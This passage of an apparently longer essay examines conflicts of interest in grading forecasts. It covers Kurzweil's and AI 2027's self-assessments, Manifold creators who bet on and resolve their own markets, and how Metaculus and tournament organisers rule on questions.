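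He also narrowed his defence of his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". In his reply to Anissimov he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were now of this kind. By October he made this claim only for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still rejected the verdict "false". He and Rennie cited much the same market forecast, which gave the chips a share of about 6 per cent by 2015 (outside memory chips, in Rennie's version). Rennie took it as proof that the chips were a niche product.

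### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's chapter on 2019, after calling for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Thirty-four people rated 105 statements, and 24 of them rated every statement. Of the 3,078 assessments, about 24 per cent were true or weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, and 65 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong compared these ratings with the earlier panel's, not with a score from Kurzweil, so they add no evidence about his self-grading, but they give a better measure of how much outside graders differ.

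On the five-point scale, a standard deviation of 0 means that everyone gave the same rating, and 2 means that half chose "true" and half "false". The average across the 105 statements was 0.97. Assessors agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of which they called false. One of these was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected by the users' glasses. Assessors disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", a phrase with no set threshold to check against.

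Splitting Kurzweil's prose into statements also caused some confusion. One reader quoted a fragment about employees' learning and skill acquisition and asked, "What is Kurzweil talking about?"

Armstrong had told the assessors to judge whether the predictions were true in 2019 itself. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but, as another reader observed, became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A grader free to allow one extra year could have counted both as successes, even though they owed little to the technological trends behind the forecast.

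### "Almost right" and "right but early"

Kurzweil's excuses are common. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Philip Tetlock started studying experts in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Over the next two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts, then asked them about the forecasts that had failed. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how they defended themselves.

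Some forecasters whose predictions failed said they had been almost right. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said they were just early and the event was still coming. Others blamed a shock they said nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met.

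Any of these may be true in a given case, since some coups do nearly succeed. But the experts showed their bias by applying the arguments unevenly. Those whose forecasts had failed readily cited near misses and bad timing, while those whose forecasts had succeeded showed much less interest in how close they had come to being wrong. Reconsidering only the failed forecasts can raise a forecaster's score but can't lower it.

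Tetlock therefore set the criteria for judging predictions before the events took place. He asked experts to assign probabilities to outcomes that had dates and thresholds and that covered every possibility without overlapping. The outcomes were often a continuation of the status quo and a change in either direction. The experts could still explain a failure afterwards, but this didn't change their score. In some cases he also asked them in advance how much a given outcome would change their confidence in their own view. When the outcome went against them, their confidence tended to change less than they had said it would.

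Kurzweil's grade of "essentially correct" gives credit to predictions that were right but early. He defended it by citing his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test (roughly, pass for human in conversation) by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he wrote, Kapor will win the bet, but Kurzweil's vision will still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect it to take far longer or never happen.

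He has a point that missing by four years on a thirty-year forecast is much better than missing by a century, and a score that records only YES or NO doesn't capture the difference. The remedy is to score the size of the error for every prediction, rather than exempt the ones that failed. Because the two men negotiated the bet's rules in detail beforehand, Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the money in this scenario, whatever he thinks of his vision.

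### Recent self-grading

Later forecasters have adopted some of Tetlock's discipline. Writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, publish predictions with probabilities each year and later report how they did. They both choose the questions and judge the answers. For 2025, Metaculus hosted their questions with $2,500 in prizes and invited the public to forecast alongside them. Readers could then compare the writers' rulings with those of Metaculus administrators. However, the writers still picked the questions and could favour easy ones.

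The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions, which its authors grade as hits, partials or misses in the next edition. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the authors publish a justification for every verdict. From 2018 to 2025 they made 69 predictions and graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. Their score is 48 per cent if partials earn no credit, 57 per cent if they earn half and 67 per cent if they earn full credit. The authors publish the first two figures together, so readers can see how much the score depends on the treatment of partials.

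A more complicated case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes, month by month, how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their headline estimate was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

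They reached that figure by grouping the predictions into categories first. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They disclosed both results and explained that they grouped the predictions because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. They also put every quantitative prediction and its resolution in a public spreadsheet.

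Outsiders can check some of these inputs easily. In the scenario, scores on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5. Other inputs came from the authors themselves. They judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what that contribution was when the scenario began. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace if one used the authors' model, or 0.66 times if one used the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

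The AI Futures Project relied on judgement to grade the scenario's descriptive passages. It judged a prediction about coding agents correct in "spirit", although it doubted that people were giving these agents many instructions through Slack or Teams, as the scenario had specified. It also conceded that one passage had already been true when it published the scenario. One reader objected that the group had reported a lead of zero to two months for the top American company without naming the company, and had never defined how often a "frequently" updated model is updated.

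Here, unlike in Kurzweil's case, an outside grader was more generous than the authors. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and about a month late, with everything due by August essentially realised by the end of September. Five months' progress in six would be about 83 per cent of the predicted pace. The two exercises covered different items, so they aren't a clean comparison, but they give no sign that the authors graded themselves too generously. Outside graders aren't always fully independent. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* scores an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its assessor spent about an hour on the rulings and revised several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

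It is hard to say which way the authors' interests pointed. A high figure would have made their scenario look accurate, but a low one would have suited the view they held by then, since their timelines had lengthened during 2025. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, as of July 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if new estimates from the outside evaluator METR were right, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. A scenario contains so many claims that its authors can find it behind schedule on one measure and ahead on another without misreporting either.

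The same uncertainty affects Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a blogger scored ten of the blog's own January forecasts in August, with help from two AI models. One forecast gave AI a 20 per cent chance of writing from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told the blogger that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. The blogger still ruled the forecast beaten "in spirit", because they had been thinking mostly of the mathematics when they made it.

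That ruling hurt the blogger's record, since a forecast of 0.2 scores far worse on a YES than on a NO. Someone protecting a score would have insisted on the wording about the paper. But the blogger also argues that the world is dangerously unprepared for fast AI progress, and an early YES supports that argument. Knowing a grader's forecast isn't always enough to tell which ruling the grader would prefer.

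In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts alongside those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting geopolitical events). He compared the forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone except the company leaders had expected too little. He found that his own forecasts were better than most but had also underestimated the pace of progress.

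He chose which forecasts to discuss and judged them himself. However, his formal forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and most of the outcomes are published figures. He also prominently reported two large misses. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He had also put the chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027 at 7 per cent, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

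Todd's looser judgements are harder to check. Of the informal numbers in an article he wrote in March 2025, he rated "about three" as on track and "three or four" as too slow. He called company leaders only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to arrive within six to 18. Under a fixed six-month deadline, anything later would be a miss. His allowance for the delay is a version of "right but early", and critics had accused his own article of repeating these leaders' hype.

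Forecasters still dispute resolutions when someone else makes them, but their arguments have less effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the organisers' team looked up the answers. One participant had predicted that leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, and the recorded figure was $30.5 billion. The participant suspected that the $4.5 billion starting point was too low, and a friend who looked into it suggested $6.4 billion. That may well be right, and it would make the growth nearly fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold. But the participant could only publish the complaint, not change the score.

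## Manifold creators who trade in and resolve their own markets

A Manifold creator's generous ruling moves mana from the traders on one side of a market to those on the other, who may include the creator, whereas Kurzweil's generous grades took nothing from anyone else. Traders can't convert mana into cash, but some buy it with real money, and at least two have lost thousands of dollars that way.

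### What a creator may do

Ruth can open her bridge market without anyone's approval. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana, and the fee for creating a market goes into a pool that traders bet against. She writes the headline and the criteria and picks a closing date.

A Manifold creator can bet on either side of her own market, using whatever she knows. Manifold has encouraged insider trading, reasoning that a market exists to bring private information into the price. Its FAQ suggests betting YES on one's own goals and letting other people bet NO, as motivation.

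While betting continues, Ruth can edit the description, answer questions and extend the closing date. An AI tool also adds dated notes to the criteria based on creators' comments. In February 2026, for example, it added a note to a market about what Manifold's next change of direction would involve. The note, labelled as an AI summary of the creator's comment, said that the launch of a separate platform called MNX didn't count. Dated notes make it easier to check later what a creator changed and when, but they don't limit what the creator can change. A user in a Manifold discussion of AI-written criteria warned that creators' "corrections" in the comments can shift the probability dramatically.

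Finally, Ruth decides the outcome. According to the FAQ, "the creator is free to use their judgment", which allows questions such as whether the creator will enjoy the metaverse. It also allows criteria that openly favour the creator. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a market called "This market will resolve to whichever resolution makes me the most Mana", in which 12 people traded. Those traders knew before they bet that a self-serving resolution would be correct, whereas traders in an ordinary market like Ruth's expect the answer to depend on the bridge.

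### Why the founders chose this

Manifold's founders, James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen, knew about the problem from the start. In the launch announcement of early 2022, James Grugett conceded that a creator could be dishonest, or that traders might disagree with a ruling, "with no recourse". He gave two reasons for accepting the risk. First, sites that insist on objective criteria end up asking only questions that are easy to settle, whereas letting creators use their own judgement allows questions like "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". Second, resolution is much simpler with one person in charge, even for more objective questions.

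Only the first reason requires the author to be the resolver, because nobody else knows whether they enjoyed the move to Miami. The second supports having a single resolver, who could be anyone. Neither is a reason to let the resolver bet. The argument for that is based on the creator's private information. It is strongest on personal questions, where the creator knows the most, but these are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

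In his 2024 talk *The Future of Prediction Markets*, James Grugett said the original plan was to let people run markets as a service, setting the question, charging trading fees and judging the result. A creator who lived on fees would have a good reason to keep traders happy. But the fees were tiny. Grugett celebrated the first creator to make a net profit, a user who calculated that he had made $1.40 after putting 50,000 mana of his own into a market on a SpaceX test flight.

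In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grugett recalled that nearly everyone, including partners at the startup investor Y Combinator, thought it was crazy to let someone create a market, trade in it and then resolve it. The exception was Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and gave the founders a grant. Grugett now credits much of Manifold's success to letting anyone ask anything. He accepts that some creators act in bad faith, but says "this system largely works".

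His main defence is that betting is voluntary, so traders who dislike how a creator resolves questions can stop betting in that creator's markets. This works best against a creator who runs many markets with checkable answers and wants people to come back. It works poorly against someone who runs one big market and leaves. Traders also have to lose once before they learn whom to avoid, and on purely personal questions they may never learn, although such markets usually attract few people and so offer less to steal.

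Since July 2023, Manifold has let traders review how a creator resolved a market, to spread information about creators' rulings. But reviewers have often just won or lost on the ruling, so a bad review may only show that the reviewer lost on a fair one. Some users instead leave Manifold altogether, as one of its staff acknowledged in reply to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, an essay by a dissatisfied trader.

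### When moderators step in

Traders can now report a ruling to Manifold's moderators. The moderators' guide is meant to balance preserving creators' autonomy, resolving markets quickly, and making unclear markets clearer. Moderators reverse blatant errors and leave defensible readings alone. The first time a creator profits from an ambiguous ruling, they give only a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious.

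These rules work well against a plain lie. If the bridge had stayed shut and Ruth had resolved the market YES, the moderators would have corrected it and she would have gained nothing. The rules work much less well when the answer is debatable, as when one lane is open. Suppose a disinterested person would have ruled NO, but Ruth, who paid 180 mana for 300 YES shares, rules YES. Her resolution stands because her reading is defensible. She collects 300 mana instead of nothing, and at worst she receives a warning.

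Suppose she does the same thing with another market a year later. For a repeat offence in an ambiguous case, under the guide, moderators should annul the market and report the creator to the administrators, who may fine or ban her. Annulment returns the 180 mana she paid, all of which she would have lost by honestly resolving the market NO. So even if the moderators catch her, she does better than if she had resolved it honestly, unless the administrators punish her or traders start to avoid her.

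Ruth has even more discretion when she resolves to a percentage. With 300 shares, she gains 3 mana for every percentage point she awards to YES. If 50 per cent would have been fair and she chooses 65, she gains 45 mana, and hardly anyone could call 65 a blatant error. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user defends percentages as "pretty exquisitely fair" when an event only partly happened. That is true if the percentage is the best reflection of events, but Ruth chooses it and profits from a higher one.

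The guide is stricter when a creator has disappeared. Moderators first try to reach the creator, and may wait a couple of months. If they can't, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation, or they annul the market. So in a close case, Manifold requires three moderators to agree but lets one creator with money on the answer decide alone. It defers to creators because they know what the question meant, and because every losing trader would have reason to appeal if moderators revisited every close call. But outsiders can't check what the creator meant, so the creator's stake matters most in close cases.

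Creators can also resolve a market too early. If a creator does so before the event, in a direction that is at least 90 per cent likely to be right, moderators ask the creator to reopen it. If the creator refuses, moderators leave the resolution in place and correct it only if events turn out differently, so a creator who holds shares in the likelier outcome is paid before the event.

Under Manifold's guidance, traders may have fun with loopholes and technicalities, but creators are expected not to exploit them in their own markets, for example by planting an odd clause and then betting on it. The moderators' guide lists no specific penalty for this.

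Manifold already has the tools to separate trading from resolving. Its list of moderator powers includes one ban that stops a user from creating, editing and resolving markets, and another that stops a user from trading. Manifold could automatically apply the first ban to anyone with a position in a market, for that market only. Instead, moderators use both bans as penalties and treat repeat offenders more harshly.

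The biggest change to creators' powers came in 2024, when Manifold was preparing to offer cash prizes. Until then, creators could annul their own markets by resolving them N/A. Annulment also cancels profits that traders have already made by selling their shares, and some traders had cashed out before Manifold could take those profits back. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explained that real money would force the site to tighten its rules, including those on N/A. Manifold later dropped the cash prizes but continued to reserve N/A for moderators and staff.

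That removed one way for a creator to get out of a losing position, though they could still do so by resolving the market to a percentage. As of 2026, the central rule in the FAQ is still "Whoever created the market gets to resolve it!"

### Three markets from 2023

In the spring of 2023, the creator of a market called "Whales vs. Minnows" lost about $29,000 betting in it, which he estimated was a fifth of his savings. The market was self-referential, meaning its outcome depended on how people bet in it, not on an outside event. Another user had already lost about $6,000 in a market of this kind. The creator had been warning Manifold about potential gambling problems for months. Manifold gave him a refund, a decision he questioned because it might encourage others to take similar risks.

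The creator had written the rules, had the formal power to resolve the market, and had far more at stake than most creators will, but he still lost. This is evidence against the idea that creators resolve markets in their own favor whenever they can. But anyone could look up how people had bet, so a false ruling would have been blatant, and moderators reverse blatant false rulings. His loss is therefore weak evidence of what creators do when the answer is unclear.

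The market on the AI extinction statement involved much smaller sums. On 20 May 2023 a new user opened three markets asking whether there would be "another well-recognized letter/statement on AI risk" by the end of May, June or July. The user already knew that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing one. Traders who didn't know this quickly bet the May market down from 50 to 10 per cent. A well-known user pushed it back up with bets of around 300 mana, then worth $3, and on 21 May the creator began buying YES too.

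The fear that he would record YES whatever happened could change the price even if it was groundless. If the real chance of a statement is *e*, and traders put the chance of a fraudulent YES at *f* when there is no statement, a YES share is worth

*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*

With *e* at 0.10 and *f* at 0.30, that is 0.37, nearly four times the real probability. Manifold's promise to correct false resolutions effectively set *f* to zero, but only for plainly false ones. Nobody had defined "well-recognized", so a creator who wanted a YES could have cited a minor open letter and called his reading defensible.

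According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, an account from Manifold's staff, CAIS asked the market's creator to delete it because a leak could weaken the statement's effect. He sold his YES shares. He later hid some comments and removed the market from public listings, as Manifold allows creators to do, but this only drew more attention to it. CAIS published the statement on 30 May, so YES was plainly the right answer.

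For a few days the creator both held a stake in the market and controlled its resolution. The creator then gave up the stake, and the market resolved correctly. The profits went to other people with inside information and to traders who had worked out what was going on. One of them put more than 150,000 mana, about $1,500, on YES after privately confronting the largest holder.

The third market, from the second half of 2023, was on whether Nonlinear would win a lawsuit if it brought one. Nonlinear, a charity incubator, had threatened to sue over published accusations about how it treated staff. A reader objected that the creator was betting in the market and should have been more open about it. The creator replied that Manifold encouraged creators to bet in their own markets. He held YES, and said he had amended the criteria a few times to make them more specific, "each time in ways that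 make it less likely to resolve YES".

If that is right, he used his control against his own position, the opposite of what a biased creator would do. However, his description leaves out the order of events. If he bought YES before tightening the criteria, he lowered the value of shares he already owned. But if he bought afterwards, he got the shares at a lower price and gave up nothing. Dated records of the edits and bets would show which happened first.

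The objector thought that doing anything similar in a real-money market would almost certainly be grossly illegal, and had found that creators who bet in their own markets "predictably" resolved them unfairly. He conceded that if Manifold was encouraging the practice, it deserved more of the blame than its users. Another participant replied that Manifold wasn't trying to imitate real-money markets. Neither side had figures, and they can't be estimated from three markets that people happened to argue about.

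### The missing study

No published study appears to have compared Manifold creators' positions in their own markets with how they resolved those markets. The closest research is on calibration, which treats recorded outcomes as correct and so can't detect false ones.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) examined resolved yes-or-no markets, excluding those that resolved N/A. About 36 per cent resolved YES. Prices were too high by around 8 percentage points on average three days after opening, and by about 1 point three days before resolution. The author suspected that a good part of the early error came from the tag for 2024 New Year's resolutions, which covered 6,082 markets, only 16 per cent of which resolved YES.

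The author had excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, but nobody knows either fact when a market is three days old. A reader pointed out this flaw, and the author agreed and said the post would be hidden because the problem was hard to fix. The broad pattern may hold under a better method, but it isn't evidence about self-resolution, because prices that start too high could reflect optimistic traders, and creators can hold NO as easily as YES.

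Comparing accuracy across platforms doesn't show whether creators resolve their markets fairly. A critic contrasted Manifold's Brier score of 0.168 with Metaculus's 0.111. Grugett replied that Manifold had more than 130,000 user-created markets, many of them personal and harder to predict. A difference in questions could produce that gap even if every market were resolved fairly.

Manifold makes bets, positions and resolutions available through an API, so outsiders could test whether creators resolve markets in their own favour. Simply counting how often a market resolves in favour of the side its creator holds would prove almost nothing. Creators would probably win well over half the time, but anyone who buys YES at 0.90 should win nine times in ten.

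Comparing the results with the price is somewhat better. Suppose the creators' side trades at 0.70 on average a week before resolution and wins 76 per cent of the time. Biased rulings could explain the extra six points, but so could private knowledge or creators making the event happen. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* complains that people can earn mana on personal markets "by doing tasks they set for themselves". Someone who bets on finishing a marathon and then finishes it has profited from a correct ruling. The comparison can also miss real bias. If everyone expects Ruth to count a single lane, the price approaches 1 before she rules, so the comparison shows little or no gap.

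A stronger test would leave the price out. Researchers would collect markets whose creators held a position at resolution, excluding those about the creators' own lives. They would show several disinterested readers the original criteria and the evidence, but not the creator's position or ruling, and ask how each market should have resolved. Where the creator disagreed with most readers, the researchers would count how many rulings helped the creator and how many hurt.

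If creators are unbiased, the two counts should be roughly equal. To detect a 60–40 split in the creators' favour with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 departures. One experienced user roughly estimates that 1 in 20 big Manifold markets has a problem with its criteria. If half of those problems led to a departure, researchers would need to review around 8,000 markets in which the creator held a position. They could reduce the reading by screening out the obvious cases first.

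Even an uneven split could have an innocent explanation. Ruth may have bought YES because she had always thought one open lane was enough. That reading would explain both her bet and her ruling. Some creators offer to buy both YES and NO at set prices, so their positions depend partly on which side other people choose to sell them. If these creators' rulings tended to favour their positions, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

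Other gaps in the data are harder to fill. Creators can bet through a second account or tip off a friend. The most scrupulous creators may not bet at all, so the results would describe only those who do. When moderators correct or annul a market, the final outcome is no longer the creator's, so a dataset of final outcomes would leave out the worst rulings. Researchers would need the creators' original rulings and every version of the resolution criteria.

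### What creators can do themselves

The simplest remedy is for creators not to bet in their own markets. The creator of the market on Manifold's next change of direction promised not to bet, "to maintain market integrity". Another Manifold creator, whose market was about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made the same promise but reserved the right to split the payout if the case ended in a way the market didn't list. Deciding how to split a payout takes a lot of judgment, but a creator who holds no shares gains no mana from any particular split.

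Abstaining from betting also helps when the creator can influence the event. In Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, traders bet on how many of the creator's comments the AI tool would add to the criteria. The creator could have changed the answer by commenting, and promised not to bet and not to comment in order to change it. Traders can check the first promise against the public record of bets, as long as the creator has only one account. They have to take the second on trust because it depends on the creator's motive. When creators abstain, though, the market loses the bets of a person who may know more than anyone else.

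Some creators publish standing rules for all their markets, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*. One commenter thought his rule on early resolution was the most controversial. Mowshowitz would resolve a market even before the outcome was known if it was trading above 95 or below 5 per cent, he agreed with the price, and too little uncertainty remained to make it interesting. For markets several years ahead, the limits were 90 and 10 per cent. He reasoned that such prices mostly reflect how long traders are willing to tie up their mana.

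Publishing the early-resolution rule in advance is fairer than deciding on the day, because traders can take it into account. But the rule still depends on whether Mowshowitz agrees with the market, and using it benefits whoever holds shares in the favoured outcome. If he held 1,000 YES shares priced at 0.95, resolving the market YES early would gain him 50 mana. A commenter asked whether the rule would also apply to his existing markets, where people had already bet without agreeing to it. A creator's own rules limit their discretion only as far as the wording does, and they combine well with a promise not to bet.

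A poll lets other people decide how a market resolves. Manifold's *Self-resolving*, a page about markets that resolve to their own final price, advises against that design because traders then profit from predicting one another and nothing ties the result to the question. It recommends a poll instead, which it describes as mostly but not completely robust to manipulation. But traders can also vote in the poll, and a creator who promises to use one for "edge cases" still decides which cases qualify. For example, Ruth could avoid a poll on her bridge market by declaring that one lane obviously counts.

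The same page describes a way to use a careful judge less often. The creator commits to a random draw that gives the market, for example, a 10 per cent chance of being resolved by a thorough investigation and otherwise annuls it (resolves it N/A). Nobody can profit by manipulating the price, since shares pay out only after an investigation. But honest forecasting also becomes less profitable, and a share with an expected profit of 0.10 would now bring 0.01. Creators would also need a moderator's agreement to use this method, because they can no longer annul markets themselves and the FAQ tells them not to count on N/A being available.

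Creators can also name an outside judge. Some do this informally, and in 2023 Manifold's staff were considering a feature for it. If the judge holds no position and is named before betting starts, the resolver has no financial stake and the creator can still trade. However, the creator still chooses the judge. The creator can also trade on their own reading of the criteria before explaining it to others, so the judge would need to control clarifications too.

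Some users want to go further and elect a government for the site. Manifold's *Governing Ourselves*, one user's blueprint, uses the example of an abandoned market on whether AI will be "friendly" in 2026. People would propose criteria, traders would bet on how satisfied the community would be with each proposal, and the proposal with the highest forecast would win. A commenter objected that whoever had the most mana could push through any result. The user replied that manipulators would lose their mana once a poll measured how satisfied people were. But the blueprint gives active creators' full control of their markets, except for moderators' actions, as one example of an inalienable right. Ruth could therefore go on betting on the bridge and deciding whether it had reopened.

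## Platform staff and tournament organisers as resolvers

If Ruth had taken her bridge question to Metaculus, someone else would have decided whether one open lane counted. That person would have had no shares in the answer and no private memory of what she meant by "reopen". Platforms that don't let authors resolve their own questions remove the author's stake from the decision, but they give that decision to an organisation with its own interests, such as running contests or satisfying a regulator.

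Ruth's question might not have qualified to be public, because Metaculus expects public questions to interest people beyond the author's friends and suggests making the others private. If it were private, Ruth would again resolve it herself. But suppose the bridge is busy enough for her question to qualify.

### How Metaculus rules on a question

The site's users elect volunteer moderators, who review each draft and ask for changes if it isn't ready. They typically approve a sound question within a week or two. In the Metaculus Cup, a series of prize tournaments, forecasters can also see and comment on most new questions on a Friday, three days before they open, according to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*. The reader who asked Ruth about the single lane in May could have raised it during such a preview, before anyone had forecast.

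Once the outcome is due, an administrator applies the resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, a ruling for either one gives the other a bad score through no fault of their own, so administrators may annul the question instead. Ruth's defensible reading would stand on Manifold and traders on her side would win their bets, whereas Metaculus administrators would probably annul the question over the same doubt, and nobody would gain or lose.

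Administrators still need judgement. If a source named in the criteria becomes defunct or inadequate, they try to find an equivalent, unless the author has ruled that out. They also have to work out what an author must have meant. One question asked whether Facebook would implement a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but the author didn't know. A literal reader could argue for YES, since the feature did arrive before 2026. Someone who took the question to be about a new feature could argue that the old one was irrelevant. The administrators took it to be about the first such feature, which meant that its premise was false, and resolved it as Ambiguous. (Metaculus introduced annulment only in April 2023, and the same ruling would probably be an annulment today, because nobody doubted the facts.)

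Metaculus contrasts this with a hypothetical question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Two such detonations occurred in 1945, but the question can stand because it is common sense that the author is asking about another one. In both examples the event had happened before the question opened, but Metaculus treats them differently because of what the author evidently wanted to know. Even a platform that gives priority to a question's text relies on the author's intent in cases like these, although someone other than the author judges that intent.

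Forecasters who disagree with a ruling can alert the administrators, who may re-resolve the question if they find they made a mistake. Moderators mediate the dispute but don't decide the outcome. If nobody raised a problem with the wording while a question was open, administrators demand stronger evidence from anyone who complains about it after the question has closed. This is a reasonable precaution, because by then forecasters usually know which reading would help them. But it also makes it harder for fair complaints to succeed when only the final events exposed a gap in the wording.

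A Metaculus Resolution Council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, who will rule on a question that Metaculus thinks could be among its most important 1 per cent. Naming the judge in advance prevents anyone from picking a sympathetic one after the event, though Metaculus may choose a replacement if a member becomes unavailable. The councils don't hear appeals, and a dispute over an ordinary question goes back to the administrators, the same small group that made the ruling.

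Most of these arguments take place in the comments under individual questions, and nobody appears to have compiled them, so there is no known error rate for Metaculus's rulings. The nearest figure is for annulments. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8 per cent. They estimate a lower rate, 3.9 per cent, for questions written by an AI system, but they built that system themselves. The estimate is also imprecise, because it comes from an expert's check of 100 questions, three of which needed annulling, and its error range is 1.1 to 8.4 per cent.

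The 8 per cent could overstate how often Metaculus publishes badly worded questions, because it may include planned annulments from conditional pairs. These pairs ask whether something will happen if a condition is met and whether it will happen if the condition isn't met. Only one of the two questions can apply, so Metaculus automatically annuls the other.

### Whether the resolver may also forecast

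Metaculus's competition rules, last revised in June 2025, bar employees of Metaculus and its partners from entering, along with those employees' immediate families and households. Contractors may enter unless their contracts forbid it. Outside competitions, Metaculus doesn't appear to have published any rule that stops administrators from forecasting on questions they resolve, or that requires them to pass such questions to a colleague. That doesn't show that any administrator has done both. An administrator who did would have the same conflict of interest as Ruth, but with a score at stake instead of mana.

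Ordinary forecasters often have a stake in the rulings they argue about. In its *Community Guidelines*, Metaculus asks them to disclose that stake and suggests the wording "I will win X points if this question resolves as I suggest it should". Disclosure is a courtesy and is not required for taking part.

X can be large. Tournaments on Metaculus use peer scores, which compare forecasters with one another. With only two entrants, who keep the same forecasts throughout, each one's score is

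100 × ln(*a*/*b*)

where *a* is the probability that the entrant gave to the recorded outcome and *b* is the probability that the rival gave to it. If one forecast 0.8 and the other 0.6, a YES gives the first entrant 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, and costs the second the same number. A NO costs the first 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69. An annulment leaves both at zero. So when the evidence starts to favour NO, the first entrant can save 69 points by persuading an administrator that the question was badly worded. With more entrants, Metaculus averages over all the rivals, but the incentive is the same.

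Peer scores reduce the advantage of picking easy questions, because an author's rivals find the same questions easy. She still has an advantage on questions where she has inside information.

### What contest organisers decide in advance

The investment firm Bridgewater Associates sponsored a tournament on Metaculus that began in January 2026, with a $30,000 prize pool. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* set the dates, the scoring method and the division of the prizes before anyone forecast. Neither company's employees could enter. Bridgewater said it might recruit some of the best performers, so it had reason to want accurate scores and no obvious reason to prefer one answer to another. Metaculus decided the outcomes "at its sole and absolute discretion", so the entrants, who had money at stake, had no say in them.

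Metaculus normally does not change prizes if it corrects a ruling after announcing the winners, though it may choose to pay extra. An entrant who loses a prize through an administrator's mistake therefore usually has to get the ruling changed before the announcement. The policy protects winners from having to return money months later. But because a late correction usually costs the organisers nothing, they have less financial incentive to get the ruling right the first time.

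Scott Alexander chooses the questions for the annual Astral Codex Ten contest, which offered $10,000 in 2025, and Metaculus hosts them. Alexander could favour topics that suit his readers, but he doesn't resolve the questions, unlike writers who grade their own yearly forecasts.

Research tournaments raise a different problem, because the organisers may hope that a particular method wins. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, dealt with this in its forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 by not letting the researchers resolve the questions. It funded rival teams to test ways of improving and combining forecasts, and supplied the questions and official answers itself. Philip Tetlock's team, which won, had a great deal to gain from winning but couldn't decide close calls in its own favour. IARPA wanted the programme to succeed, but that gave it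 no clear reason to prefer YES or NO on any one question.

A research group that runs its own contest doesn't have that protection, so it has to limit its discretion in some other way. It can consult outsiders who don't know the hypothesis, as the contest with the disputed Senate question promised to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, takes a different approach in ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. Many of the questions are about whether a regularly published figure will rise, so the organisers have little to decide beyond which series to use. Bosse and colleagues object that questions made from recurring data tend to be trivial or closely related to one another. ForecastBench also takes questions from forecasting platforms, including Manifold, where the creator of a market may have resolved it while holding a position in it.

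Some questions are about events too far off to wait for. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the same institute asked about events as late as 2100, and rewarded long-range forecasts partly by how well participants predicted one another's answers. This method doesn't need anyone to rule on the event, which removes the chance to rule in one's own favour. But participants then do best by guessing what others will say, a weakness that Manifold's self-resolving markets share.

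### Kalshi and the death of Ali Khamenei

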